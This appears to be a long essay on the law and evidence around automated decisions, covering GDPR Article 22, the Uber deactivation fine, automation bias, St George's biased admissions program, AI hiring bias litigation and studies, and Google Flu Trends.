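In *Computer Power and Human Reason*, published two years earlier, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had argued more fully for keeping some decisions from computers. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning a user's statements back into questions. ELIZA understood nothing, yet his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room while she typed to it, and the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby proposed that such programs could one day treat several hundred patients an hour.

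The proposal disturbed Weizenbaum more than the program did. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had asked what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer, and thought the answer was nothing. Weizenbaum replied that this was the wrong question, because even if a computer could do a judge's work, giving it that work might still be wrong.

Weizenbaum argued, roughly, that people understand one another partly because they have lived similar lives. They have had bodies and parents, have been ill, and expect to die. A computer could hold a description of all this without having lived any of it. He thought some decisions, such as how to punish a person or how to treat one in despair, require that understanding, so a machine should not make them, however good its results look. He also distinguished deciding, which we can reduce to calculation, from choosing, which takes judgment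 and which the chooser must answer for.

In his review, "An Unreasonable Book", McCarthy criticised the book for moralising that was both vehement and vague. The charge of vagueness is partly fair, because Weizenbaum gives judges and therapists as examples but offers no test for less clear cases, such as whether a computer may refuse a mortgage. A harder objection is that the principle that only a human may judge a defendant could harm the defendant. If a tired judge would jail an innocent person whom a program would release, that person might reasonably prefer the program.

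Weizenbaum's position has an advantage over most objections to automated decisions because better machines do not weaken it. Someone who opposes a scoring program because it makes mistakes has to drop the objection once the mistakes become rare. The 1978 law resembled Weizenbaum's position in its treatment of courts, where it ruled out the profile altogether, but it was less strict about everything else.

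### Four conditions

For years few other countries had a rule like France's. The first data protection laws in Germany did not include one, and neither did the first international treaty on the subject, in 1981. The rule spread through the European Community's 1995 Data Protection Directive, which required every member state to pass a similar law.

The European Commission, which drafts European laws, proposed a rule against decisions made by computer alone in 1990, at first with no exceptions. It argued that large institutions could otherwise decide about people from their "data shadow" alone, leaving them no way to influence the result. In 1992 it added that a computer's output looks so objective that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. This tendency, now called automation bias, is an odd reason for a rule that relies on adding a human, as the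 experiments described below show.

Bygrave (2000) explained in *Minding the machine* that Article 15 of the directive applied only when four conditions were all met. There had to be a decision, it had to have legal effects or significantly affect the person, it had to rest solely on automated processing, and the processing had to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work.

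All of these were vague. Bygrave thought that a process could count as a decision even if its owner called it advice, provided the owner was likely to act on it. A decision could be significant even if it changed nothing, as when a psychological test leads an employer to hire none of the applicants. He also thought that being judged by a machine might sometimes be a significant effect in itself, because it insults a person's dignity. But the person's own reaction was not enough to determine whether an effect was significant. A customer may be pleased with the loan a program offers her without knowing that the program ignored a fact that would have qualified her for a better one.

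The directive also had exceptions. A company could make an automated decision when entering into or carrying out a contract if it gave the customer what she asked for or protected her interests in some other way, such as by letting her give her point of view. A national law could authorise other automated decisions if it contained safeguards.

### The trouble with "solely"

A strict reading of "solely" would make the rule useless, since no decision is purely a machine's if a person wrote the program. Bygrave proposed the more practical reading that a decision rests solely on automated processing if nobody exercises any real influence on its outcome, even when a person signs it.

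That reading is surely right, but it is hard to enforce. An outsider can see that a company employs reviewers but cannot easily tell whether they think about the decisions they approve. A company could therefore keep its software and avoid the rule by hiring someone to click "approve". In 2014, while debating a new law, the European Parliament tried to close this gap by covering decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing. The member states did not accept this wording, so the law kept the word "solely".

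The new law was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects. The article drops the directive's fourth condition, so the right applies even when the processing doesn't evaluate someone's personality or conduct.

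There are three exceptions. An organisation may decide automatically if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Where it relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. It may use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, only under narrower conditions. The exception for consent was a concession. When drafting the directive, the Commission had refused to accept consent as a justification, understandably, since an applicant who needs a loan will agree to almost anything.

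Lawyers also disagreed about whether Article 22 is a prohibition or a right that people have to invoke. Djeffal explains that if the rule binds a company only when somebody complains, the company can break it and count on most people never complaining.

### The right to an explanation

The EU's Court of Justice settled that dispute in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, where it also treated a credit score as a decision because banks relied heavily on it. The judges read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle that applies even if the person affected does not invoke it.

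The judges interpreted the word "decision" broadly because they thought a narrower reading would leave people with no protection. A bank had refused a woman a loan, and she asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score. SCHUFA told her the score and some general information, and said that the rest was a trade secret. If the bank's refusal had counted as the only decision, SCHUFA would have owed her no explanation, and the bank could not have given her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

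The GDPR left unclear what an explanation had to contain. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, but from 2016 onwards scholars disagreed about whether this gave people a right to have their own case explained. The court ruled on the question in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated check rated her a bad credit risk. When she asked why, the agency cited trade secrecy.

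The judges held that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. Giving her a formula would not be enough. The agency might meet the requirement by telling her how different data would have changed the result. If it believed the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it had to give the material to a court or regulator, which would weigh her interests against the agency's.

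An agency can produce the second kind of explanation even for a program that nobody fully understands. It runs the program again with one fact changed and finds, for example, that the woman would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years. This helps her see what would have changed the result, but it doesn't establish whether length of residence is a good reason to refuse someone a phone.

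Explanations can also defeat a legitimate purpose. Djeffal gives the example of software that selects tax returns for closer inspection. German law keeps the software's workings secret because anyone who knew them could write a return that avoided selection. He suggests that in such cases an independent inspector may protect taxpayers better than individual explanations would.

### Uber's deactivated drivers

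The largest penalty under Article 22 followed a complaint by about 170 French Uber drivers. A human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, filed it with the French data protection authority in 2020. Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so the case went to the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP).

The software was simple compared with the agents of the last section. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), it tracked drivers' behaviour and passenger ratings, and acted when one of these crossed a threshold. If it flagged a driver for taking a needless detour to raise the fare, or for accepting trips without meaning to complete them, it suspended the account for suspected fraud. Low ratings also led to suspension, and persistently low ones to permanent removal. The AP found that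 no person took part in these decisions between 2018 and 2022. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French authority CNIL, describes a "complete absence of human intervention". The effect on drivers was significant because they cannot earn money through Uber while their accounts are blocked.

The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about how it made these decisions. It calculated the fine from Uber's turnover, which was about €44.5 billion worldwide in 2025. The legal maximum is 4% of worldwide annual turnover, or roughly €1.78 billion, and the AP imposed a little under half of that.

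Uber called the decision wrong and the fine disproportionate. It told Reuters that its policies include human review and let drivers dispute a suspension. It said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also said it had never automated a permanent deactivation, a claim that directly contradicts the AP's account. According to Uber, few drivers were affected, and in 2021 it deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings.

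The AP has not published the total number of drivers affected, so the fine per driver cannbe calculated only roughly. Dividing the fine by 126 gives about €6.5 million each, which sounds absurd, but 126 is the figure for one year and one ground, while the case covered several years and included the fraud suspensions. The size of the fine also depends more on the size of the company than on the number of people harmed, because a fine equal to the drivers' lost income would have little effect on a company as large as Uber. Uber's complaint that the fine is disproportionate has some merit, and a court may well reduce it, but the complaint does not address whether a person looked at the cases.

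An Amsterdam court had already considered a closely related question in a case brought by four drivers whose accounts had been deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber did have reviewers, but *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that, for three of the four drivers, the court found Uber had not shown the review to be meaningful. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that the reviewers had enough information and authority to change the result. The ruling gave legal force to a reading of "solely" close to Bygrave's.

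Uber has stopped the conduct and appealed, and no court had made a final ruling as of 8 October 2026, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The appeal may take years. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that courts had annulled, or companies were contesting, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines that regulators had announced under the GDPR. The drivers receive none of the fine, though a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data is preparing a class action for compensation. The rule worked as a remedy to the extent that the practice ended, but the decision came six years after the complaint, and the drivers needed support from two organisations.

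### Whether a reviewer catches the mistakes

The law is based on the assumption that it would have helped if a capable person at Uber had reviewed every flag. Psychologists have been testing whether this kind of review helps since the 1990s.

In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some worked with a computerised aid that was usually right but occasionally failed to report an event. Students without the aid noticed 97% of those events, and students with it noticed 59%. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, most students followed it, even though their instruments showed it was wrong.

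The effect is not limited to students in a laboratory, who may not care much about an imaginary aeroplane. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found a similar effect among 27 radiologists who classified mammograms with the help of suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, very experienced readers classified 82% of the images correctly and inexperienced readers 80%. When it was wrong, experience helped a good deal, but very experienced readers still classified only 46% correctly, compared with 20% for inexperienced readers.

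A reviewer can also overrule a program when it is right. Suppose a program gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, and a reviewer catches half of its 100 mistakes, which is better than most people manage in these experiments, but wrongly reverses one in ten of its correct answers. She fixes 50 cases and spoils 90, leaving 860 right. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve results when the person alone was better than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI alone was better.

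The most encouraging evidence comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a program scores the risk to children named in calls to a child protection hotline and staff decide which calls to investigate. For a time, the fault put wrong scores on their screens. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues reported in 2020 that the staff were less likely to follow the program when the score was wrong than when it was right, although nobody had told them about the fault. Unlike the students and radiologists, the staff knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's history.

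So a reviewer's knowledge beyond the score seems to matter a great deal. The Amsterdam court made a similar point when it objected that nobody had heard the drivers. A reviewer who sees only a map of a detour has no better evidence than the software, but a driver can tell her that the road was closed.

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, reached a harsher conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that require some form of human oversight and argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight required. He thought the policies also did harm by making faulty programs look safe. The French legislators had feared that people would use computers to avoid responsibility. Green argued that oversight policies also let agencies avoid it, because an agency can buy a bad system, have an official review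 its decisions, and blame the official when the system fails.

Before an agency adopts a program, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that its reviewers can do the job, and he would give the public a chance to reject the proposal. This would be better than assuming that review works, but it is slow, and it is designed for governments, so it would not have applied to Uber. His criticism is strongest against routine checking, where an employee looks at file after file, and weaker against a right of appeal, because a person who appeals brings facts that the program did not have.

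### Moves to loosen the rule

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose new rules took effect in February 2026, organisations may make most significant decisions by computer alone. They must tell the person affected and allow her to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old restriction remains for decisions that use sensitive data. The Act also writes the practical reading of "solely" into law by defining a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it.

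The change moves human review from before the decision to after it, and the person affected has to request it. Someone who accepts the experiments on routine checking may think that this gives up little, and may even prefer a serious review on request to a token review for everybody. But PPC Land reports that in a survey by the AP, almost 40% of people in the Netherlands did not know they could demand human intervention, and a driver who has just lost his income is in a poor position to study the law.

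In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a weaker Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify digital law and save businesses up to €5 billion by 2029. At present, a company that wants to rely on the contract exception may have to explain why a person could not have made the decision just as well. Under the proposal, automation could count as necessary even if a person could have made the decision. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who works for the campaigning network European Digital Rights (EDRi), objected in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* that a company could then make automation "necessary" by designing its service around it. Turki describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute, which found that the proposal would have strengthened Uber's position in the Amsterdam case.

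The member states' first draft, from February 2026, deleted the change and kept the ban on fully automated decisions, according to the German news site netzpolitik.org in *Datenschutz-Reform*. EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In June, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the member states had abandoned simplification in the talks and would leave companies with more uncertainty.

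The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, writes that the Council wants to make most uses of data easier, often at the expense of data protection. But the detailed summary in the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* lists no change to Article 22, which suggests that the Council kept the deletion. The European Parliament must adopt its own position before negotiations can start, and had not yet done so by 24 November, according to the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's bulletin of that date, *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

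## A medical school's admissions program and automated hiring

The French legislators of 1978 wanted people to stay involved when an institution judged someone. A year later Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, finished a program that automated the first round of student selection. By 1982 the program alone decided which applicants got an interview. It marked down women and people with non-European names because the staff it replaced had done so.

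### How the program chose

St George's had 150 places a year and about 2,000 applicants. It interviewed about a quarter of them and offered places to about 70% of those interviewed, according to *A blot on the profession*, a British Medical Journal editorial (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988). The school therefore rejected most applicants without an interview. Franglen, one of the assessors who read the application forms, wanted to save time and hoped that a program would also remove inconsistencies between assessors.

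He studied how he and his colleagues graded applicants, wrote rules to imitate their grading, and adjusted the rules until the results matched. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* describes a 1979 trial in which the program and the human assessors graded the same applicants and agreed 90 to 95% of the time. This showed only that the program imitated the assessors well, but the school's administrators took it as proof that the program could replace them. Nobody had checked whether the assessors were choosing the applicants who would make the best doctors.

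The application form had no question about race, so the program used applicants' surnames and places of birth to classify them as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". It could deduct 15 points from an applicant's score for having a non-European name, and it deducted an average of three points for being a woman.

In November 1986, Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, walked past an office where an administrator, William Evans, was entering applications. Collier (2020), in *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, recalls asking Evans to enter one applicant as male and Caucasian, which gave a score of 19. When Evans changed the same applicant to female and non-Caucasian, the score became 37. Low scores were better, so the school would have interviewed the applicant at 19 and rejected the same applicant at 37. The 18-point difference is the sum of the two penalties.

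### What the commission found

Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke, a psychiatrist, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced Britain's law against racial discrimination. In February 1988 the commission found that the school had broken that law. As many as 60 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race, though *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) attributes this number to race alone. If those 60 had done as well at interview as everyone else, about 42 would have received an offer.

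The 1979 trial could not have revealed this, because sixty people are 3% of 2,000 and the program and the assessors already disagreed about 5 to 10% of applicants.

The make-up of the student body did not reveal it either. About 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Younge explains that many of these students had got in through clearing, the late round in which British universities fill remaining places once exam results are out. They got in on their grades after the normal procedure had failed to admit them. Of the non-Caucasian students, 37% came in through clearing, compared with 11% of the Caucasians.

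Lowry and Macpherson stressed that the program was "not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the system". This shifts the blame from the program to the staff. It also raises the question of what was happening at the other London schools, which often had worse figures and had no program to inspect.

John Wrench, a researcher on ethnic relations, cited St George's as one of the rare cases where someone could prove prejudice in selection, in *Access of ethnic minorities to higher education in Britain*, edited by Goulbourne and Lewis-Meeks (1993). The program's code contained a numerical penalty for non-European names. Statistics can show that a group is under-represented, but not how much of the gap comes from prejudice, because nobody can observe what selectors are thinking. Figures elsewhere in the same volume illustrate this difficulty. British universities accepted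 53.5% of white applicants and 26.7% of black applicants in 1990, but the groups also differed in their grades and in the courses they applied for.

Still, that number had been in the program for years. Evans raised the matter in 1984, and his manager told him to keep it confidential. A committee reviewed the program and let it continue after Franglen assured its members that the rules came from past admissions and would have little effect. When Collier asked the dean how the school selected students, the dean said Collier would not understand the program. The school later maintained that it had not known about the racial element, which is hard to reconcile with the committee's review. The commission criticised both the many staff who did not know what the program contained and those who knew and did not report it.

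The school scrapped the program and offered places to three people it had previously rejected. The commission could have issued a formal notice against the school but chose not to. A minister's written answer in UK Parliament's *St. George's medical school* confirms that the school accepted the allegations as proven. The commission also recommended that the national application form ask about ethnic origin, because without that information about applicants, nobody could tell whether a school was unfairly rejecting some groups. National monitoring began in 1990.

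### Three kinds of bias

In 1996 Batya Friedman, a computer scientist, and Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher, published *Bias in Computer Systems*, which is still the usual starting point for discussing such cases. They called a system biased if it discriminates against some people both systematically and unfairly. A program that loses one application in a thousand at random is faulty, but it is not biased by this definition because the losses are not systematic. Consistently rejecting people who failed their exams is systematic, but most people would think it fair.

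Friedman and Nissenbaum divided bias into three types by its source. Pre-existing bias comes from the attitudes and practices of people or institutions and enters the system with or without anyone's intention. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology or from the way designers turn a human matter into something a computer can process. Their example was a flight booking system whose small screen could show only a few flights at a time, which gave an advantage to the airlines listed first. Emergent bias appears only in use, when the system is applied to people or circumstances its designers had not planned for. Their example was a program that matched American medical graduates with hospitals. It dated from a time when few graduates were married to one another, and it began to disadvantage couples as more women became doctors.

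The bias at St George's was mostly pre-existing, but some of it was technical. An assessor who hesitated over an unfamiliar surname might still have been won over by a teacher's reference, whereas the program applied a fixed penalty. The program also inferred race from surname and birthplace, which must have misclassified some people, such as a black applicant born in London and called Johnson. Emergent bias was more a risk than a documented fact. Once the program did all the first-round selection, the school had no new human gradings to compare it with, so if staff had become fairer by 1986, the program would still have applied the standards of 1979.

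The division is useful because each kind of bias needs a different remedy. Better programming can correct technical bias, but a program that accurately copies a prejudiced panel's decisions has no programming mistake to fix. Emergent bias requires someone to keep checking the system after it is in use.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

In 2014, Amazon's engineers began building a tool to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Unlike Franglen, who wrote his rules by hand, they did not know what rules their program followed. Reuters reported in 2018 that they had trained it on ten years of résumés sent to the company, most of them from men. The program learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to downgrade graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs such as "executed", which appeared more often on men's résumés.

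The engineers made the program neutral towards the particular words they had found, but they could not rule out that it would sort men from women in other ways. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. According to Reuters, recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. The tool's bias was pre-existing, like that of the St George's program, but nobody could remove it by deleting a single penalty.

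### *Mobley v. Workday*

The largest current dispute concerns software from Workday, an American company whose products more than 11,500 organisations use to manage staff, pay and recruitment. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through employers' Workday systems and was rejected every time. According to Financial Express' *'Job application rejected at 1:30 AM'*, a rejection that arrived in the middle of a weekend night convinced him that no person had read his application. He sued in February 2023.

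Mobley and the applicants who have joined him rely mainly on disparate impact, the American legal doctrine that a practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification, even if nobody intended the harm. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, they argue that Workday's tools learned from historical hiring data and apply a common logic across employers. Workday denies this. In ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*, a spokesperson says that the tools look only at qualifications, that the company tests them rigorously, and that its customers make the hiring decisions.

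SCHUFA defended its credit scores in much the same way. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday could be acting as the employers' agent, though she dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. The applicants have won most of the preliminary arguments since then. In March 2026, HR Dive reported, Lin ruled that the federal law against age discrimination protects job applicants as well as employees. In June she largely refused to dismiss the claims under Californian law. She also let one applicant, who has asthma and has survived cancer, argue that the software screened her out because of patterns left by medical leave and treatment. Even if a tool considers only qualifications, a gap in work history could act as a proxy for disability, much as a postcode can for race.

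None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminates. The two sides are now arguing over whether the applicants may sue together. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to go forward as a group action, and more than 15,000 people have joined it. In September 2026 the applicants asked her to approve wider groups for race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the existing age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out the company's reasons. The case concerns three features, built by two companies and trained on different data, and each employer decides whether to switch them on. The first compares the skills on a résumé with those in the job advertisement. Workday says most customers have never used it, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats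 à un emploi*. The second rates how well an application fits the job, and the third searches for past applicants who might suit a new vacancy.

If that is right, many of the 15,000 may never have received a score, and a single trial could not settle everyone's claim. But breaking up the group would make it harder to prove disparate impact, which shows up only in a comparison of many applicants' results. One person's rejections, even a hundred, are weak evidence of it. *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the applicants also argue that suing one by one would be too expensive and complex to be realistic. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

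### Testing language models with invented applicants

Researchers can test the language models that employers can now use to read résumés without a court's permission, using an old method called the correspondence experiment. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with about 5,000 invented résumés and assigned the names at random. Résumés with typically white names got about 50% more calls from employers than those with typically black names. Researchers can repeat this experiment on a language model hundreds of thousands of times.

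The early results resembled those at St George's. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested three models that rank documents by similarity, using more than 500 résumés and 500 job descriptions. The models favoured white-associated names in 85% of the tests and women's names in only 11%. These percentages measure how often a preference appeared, not how large it was.

Later studies have mostly found smaller effects, and not always in the expected direction. Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) had five language models score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, with names assigned at random. Women scored higher than men with similar qualifications, and black men scored lower than white men. At a given hiring threshold, these differences changed the chance of getting the job by one to three percentage points. Human recruiters are not obviously better. When Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher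 Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to large American employers, those with typically black names were about two percentage points less likely to get a reply.

Other researchers have found that models favour the groups people expected them to harm. Johann Gaebler and colleagues (2025) altered real applications for teaching jobs in a large American school district and found that the models slightly favoured women and non-white candidates. They suspected that this came from the later stages of training, when companies try to correct biases. David Rozado (2025) gave 22 models pairs of equally matched CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, for 70 occupations. Across 30,800 decisions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. They also chose whichever candidate came first in the prompt 63.5% of the time. This larger effect is a clear case of technical bias rather than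 prejudice, and an employer can cancel it by running each comparison in both orders.

Hayate Iso and colleagues (2025) found that recent models showed less bias by race and sex than older ones but still showed considerable bias by educational background. An audit limited to race and sex would miss this educational bias, even though where someone studied often reflects their parents' wealth.

Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) found that an instruction not to discriminate kept the models' bias low in simple tests. When they added realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of black and female candidates. A model can therefore pass such an audit and still discriminate once an employer writes its own prompt. When the researchers neutralised the patterns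 in the models' internal activity that corresponded to race and sex, the gap usually fell below one point.

Jiannan Xu, Gujie Li and Jane Yi Jiang (2025) found that language models tend to prefer résumés they wrote themselves. In their simulations of 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés. Friedman and Nissenbaum would have called this emergent bias, since it depends on applicants having recently started to use chatbots.

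All these studies used invented or altered applications, and newer models have since replaced many of those tested, so the results do not show which way a particular employer's system is biased today. But they undermine the assumption that a model trained on human writing must reproduce human prejudice in the same direction and to the same degree.

### Whether a program is easier to correct than a committee

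Some economists and lawyers think cases such as St George's count in favour of algorithms. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued that a program can make discrimination easier to prove, provided the law requires its owner to keep the data and the design choices behind it. A manager who rejects a black applicant can always give another reason, and may sincerely believe it. Collier took only a few minutes to rerun the admissions program with an applicant's race changed, a test nobody can run on a manager's decision.

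Mullainathan added in a 2019 newspaper article that biased programs are also easier to repair. Someone can change a line of code or retrain a model, but changing the minds of thousands of recruiters is slow and may not work. Medical admissions after 1988 support this. The program's bias ended when the school stopped using it, but bias continued among human selectors. Times Higher Education's *Skewed selection needs rethink* describes a 1990s study that found ethnic minority applicants to British medical schools were still less likely to get in than white applicants with equivalent grades, by a factor of 1.46. The best predictor was whether they had a European surname. The disadvantage had shrunk since 1986, but it took a large survey to measure it.

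The argument is sound, but it depends on somebody being able and willing to look. Collier could run his test only because Evans's door was open. The applicants suing Workday asked for the results of the company's own bias tests, and in May 2026 a magistrate judge refused. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* explains that legal privilege protected the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results. The ruling may be correct, and it may encourage companies to test their products candidly. But it also means that rejected applicants may never see the best evidence about whether the software discriminates.

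New York City has tried to solve this by law. Since 2023, employers there who use certain automated hiring tools have had to commission an independent audit every year and publish the results. The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it passes 30% of men and 20% of women, for example, the ratio is two thirds, below the four fifths that American regulators have long used as a warning sign. But employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024, they found published audits for 18. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

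A human reviewer does not make up for a missing audit. Wilson, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose candidates for interview with simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose white and non-white candidates at about equal rates. When the recommendations were severely biased, they followed them about 90% of the time.

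## Google Flu Trends and prediction without explanation in science

A program can rank résumés by facts that tend to go with good job performance, without an explanation of why some people perform well. In June 2008 Chris Anderson, the editor of the technology magazine *Wired*, argued that science could work in the same way. Five months later, Google launched Google Flu Trends, which used Google searches to estimate how much flu there was in the United States. It became the best-known test of Anderson's idea, and it missed the first wave of the 2009 flu pandemic.

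### "Correlation is enough"

Two quantities are correlated when they tend to rise and fall together. Searches for high school basketball and cases of flu both rise in the American winter, although neither causes the other. Scientists therefore usually treat a correlation as a starting point. They propose a mechanism that would produce it, work out what else that mechanism would imply, and test those implications.

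In *The End of Theory*, Anderson (2008) declared this procedure nearly obsolete. With enough data, he wrote, "Correlation is enough", and researchers could let algorithms find patterns without a hypothesis. He pointed to Google, which ranked web pages without knowing why one was better than another, and to the biologist J. Craig Venter, who had sequenced DNA from the ocean and discovered thousands of species of bacteria without knowing what they looked like or how they lived.

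Anderson was right that people can often predict without explaining. A farmer can predict rain from a falling barometer without knowing any meteorology. But he needs an explanation if he wants to change the outcome, since pushing the needle back up will not stop the rain. He also needs one when conditions change. If he carries the barometer up a mountain, the needle falls because the air is thinner, and he has to know what the instrument measures to realise that the drop does not signal a storm. Venter's work also relied on more theory than Anderson acknowledged. Biologists can infer an unfamiliar species from an unfamiliar DNA sequence only because they know how organisms inherit DNA.

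### How Google built the model

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects doctors' reports on the share of visits that are for flu-like illness, but publishes the figures after a delay of one to two weeks. Google hoped to estimate them within about a day. *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2009) explained the method that Google and the CDC used.

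They took the 50 million most common search queries in the United States and calculated what share of all searches each one made up, week by week, in nine regions. They then tested how well each query alone could reproduce the CDC's figures, using the equation

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + ε

*P* is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, *Q* is the query's share of searches, and ε is the error. The logit of *x* is the natural logarithm of *x*/(1 − *x*), and using it keeps the estimates between 0 and 100%. Fitting a model sets the two β values. Fitting one for each of 50 million queries in each of nine regions meant fitting 450 million models.

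Google had 128 weeks of official figures for each region. It fitted each model to 96 of them and checked the estimates against the other 32, repeating this with different weeks until every week had been used as a check. It then ranked the queries by their average correlation with the official figures and found that combining the top 45 worked best. All 45 had some connection with flu, such as a symptom, a remedy or a complication. Searches about basketball were among the next 55, and the results got sharply worse when the team added query 81, "oscar nominations". The paper describes an automatic cut-off that happened to exclude basketball, though some later accounts suggest that Google's engineers removed it themselves.

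The final model's estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the official figures for 42 later weeks, which Google had not used to fit it. Its makers were more modest than Anderson, writing that it should not replace traditional surveillance and that panic among healthy people could make its estimates too high.

### Matches by chance

Suppose we record only whether flu rose or fell each week, and searches for an unrelated term are equally likely to rise or fall. The term then has a 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, chance of matching flu for ten weeks in a row. If all 50 million terms were unrelated to flu, about 49,000 would match for ten weeks by chance, about 48 would match for 20 weeks, and probably none would match for 30.

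By this reckoning, 128 weeks would have been plenty if each week had been a separate test. But Google's 128 weeks covered only four flu seasons, and anything that rises every winter will match flu for months at a time. If a million of the terms rise every winter, and each has a one-in-ten chance of peaking at about the same time as flu in any given year, about 100 of them will do so four years running, more than twice as many terms as Google kept. Requiring a match in all nine regions makes such accidents rarer, but the regions have their winters at the same time.

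The 42 extra weeks could not expose this weakness, because they included another ordinary winter, and a model that had partly learned to recognise winter would still have passed the test.

### The missed wave and the overestimates

A new strain of flu, H1N1, reached the United States in the spring of 2009. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) compared Google's estimates with official figures over ten flu seasons in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*. They found that the model's estimate of the extra illness in this first wave was only one-fortieth to one-thirtieth of the official level. From May to August, its national estimates stayed below the level expected without an epidemic.

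*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and CDC staff, examined why the model underestimated flu during the pandemic. Almost half the searches in the model were about complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia, including the misspelling "pnumonia", and only 2% contained the word "flu". During the pandemic, people searched for complications less than expected. Searches for "symptoms of flu" still tracked the official figures, but searches for "symptoms of pneumonia" fell well below them.

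In earlier years both queries had followed the figures closely, so Google had no reason in the data to prefer one to the other. A doctor could have given one, because how many people develop pneumonia depends on the strain and on who catches it. Cook and colleagues could not say exactly why searches changed, and the time of year may also have mattered, but this is still the best example in this case of what an explanation could have added.

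They nevertheless judged that the original model had performed well over the pandemic as a whole, because its estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the official figures. They also reported that its typical error had tripled. Olson and colleagues objected that correlation is a poor measure of success. If the true figures are 2%, 4% and 6%, and the estimates are 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.6%, the correlation is perfect even though every estimate is a tenth of the true figure.

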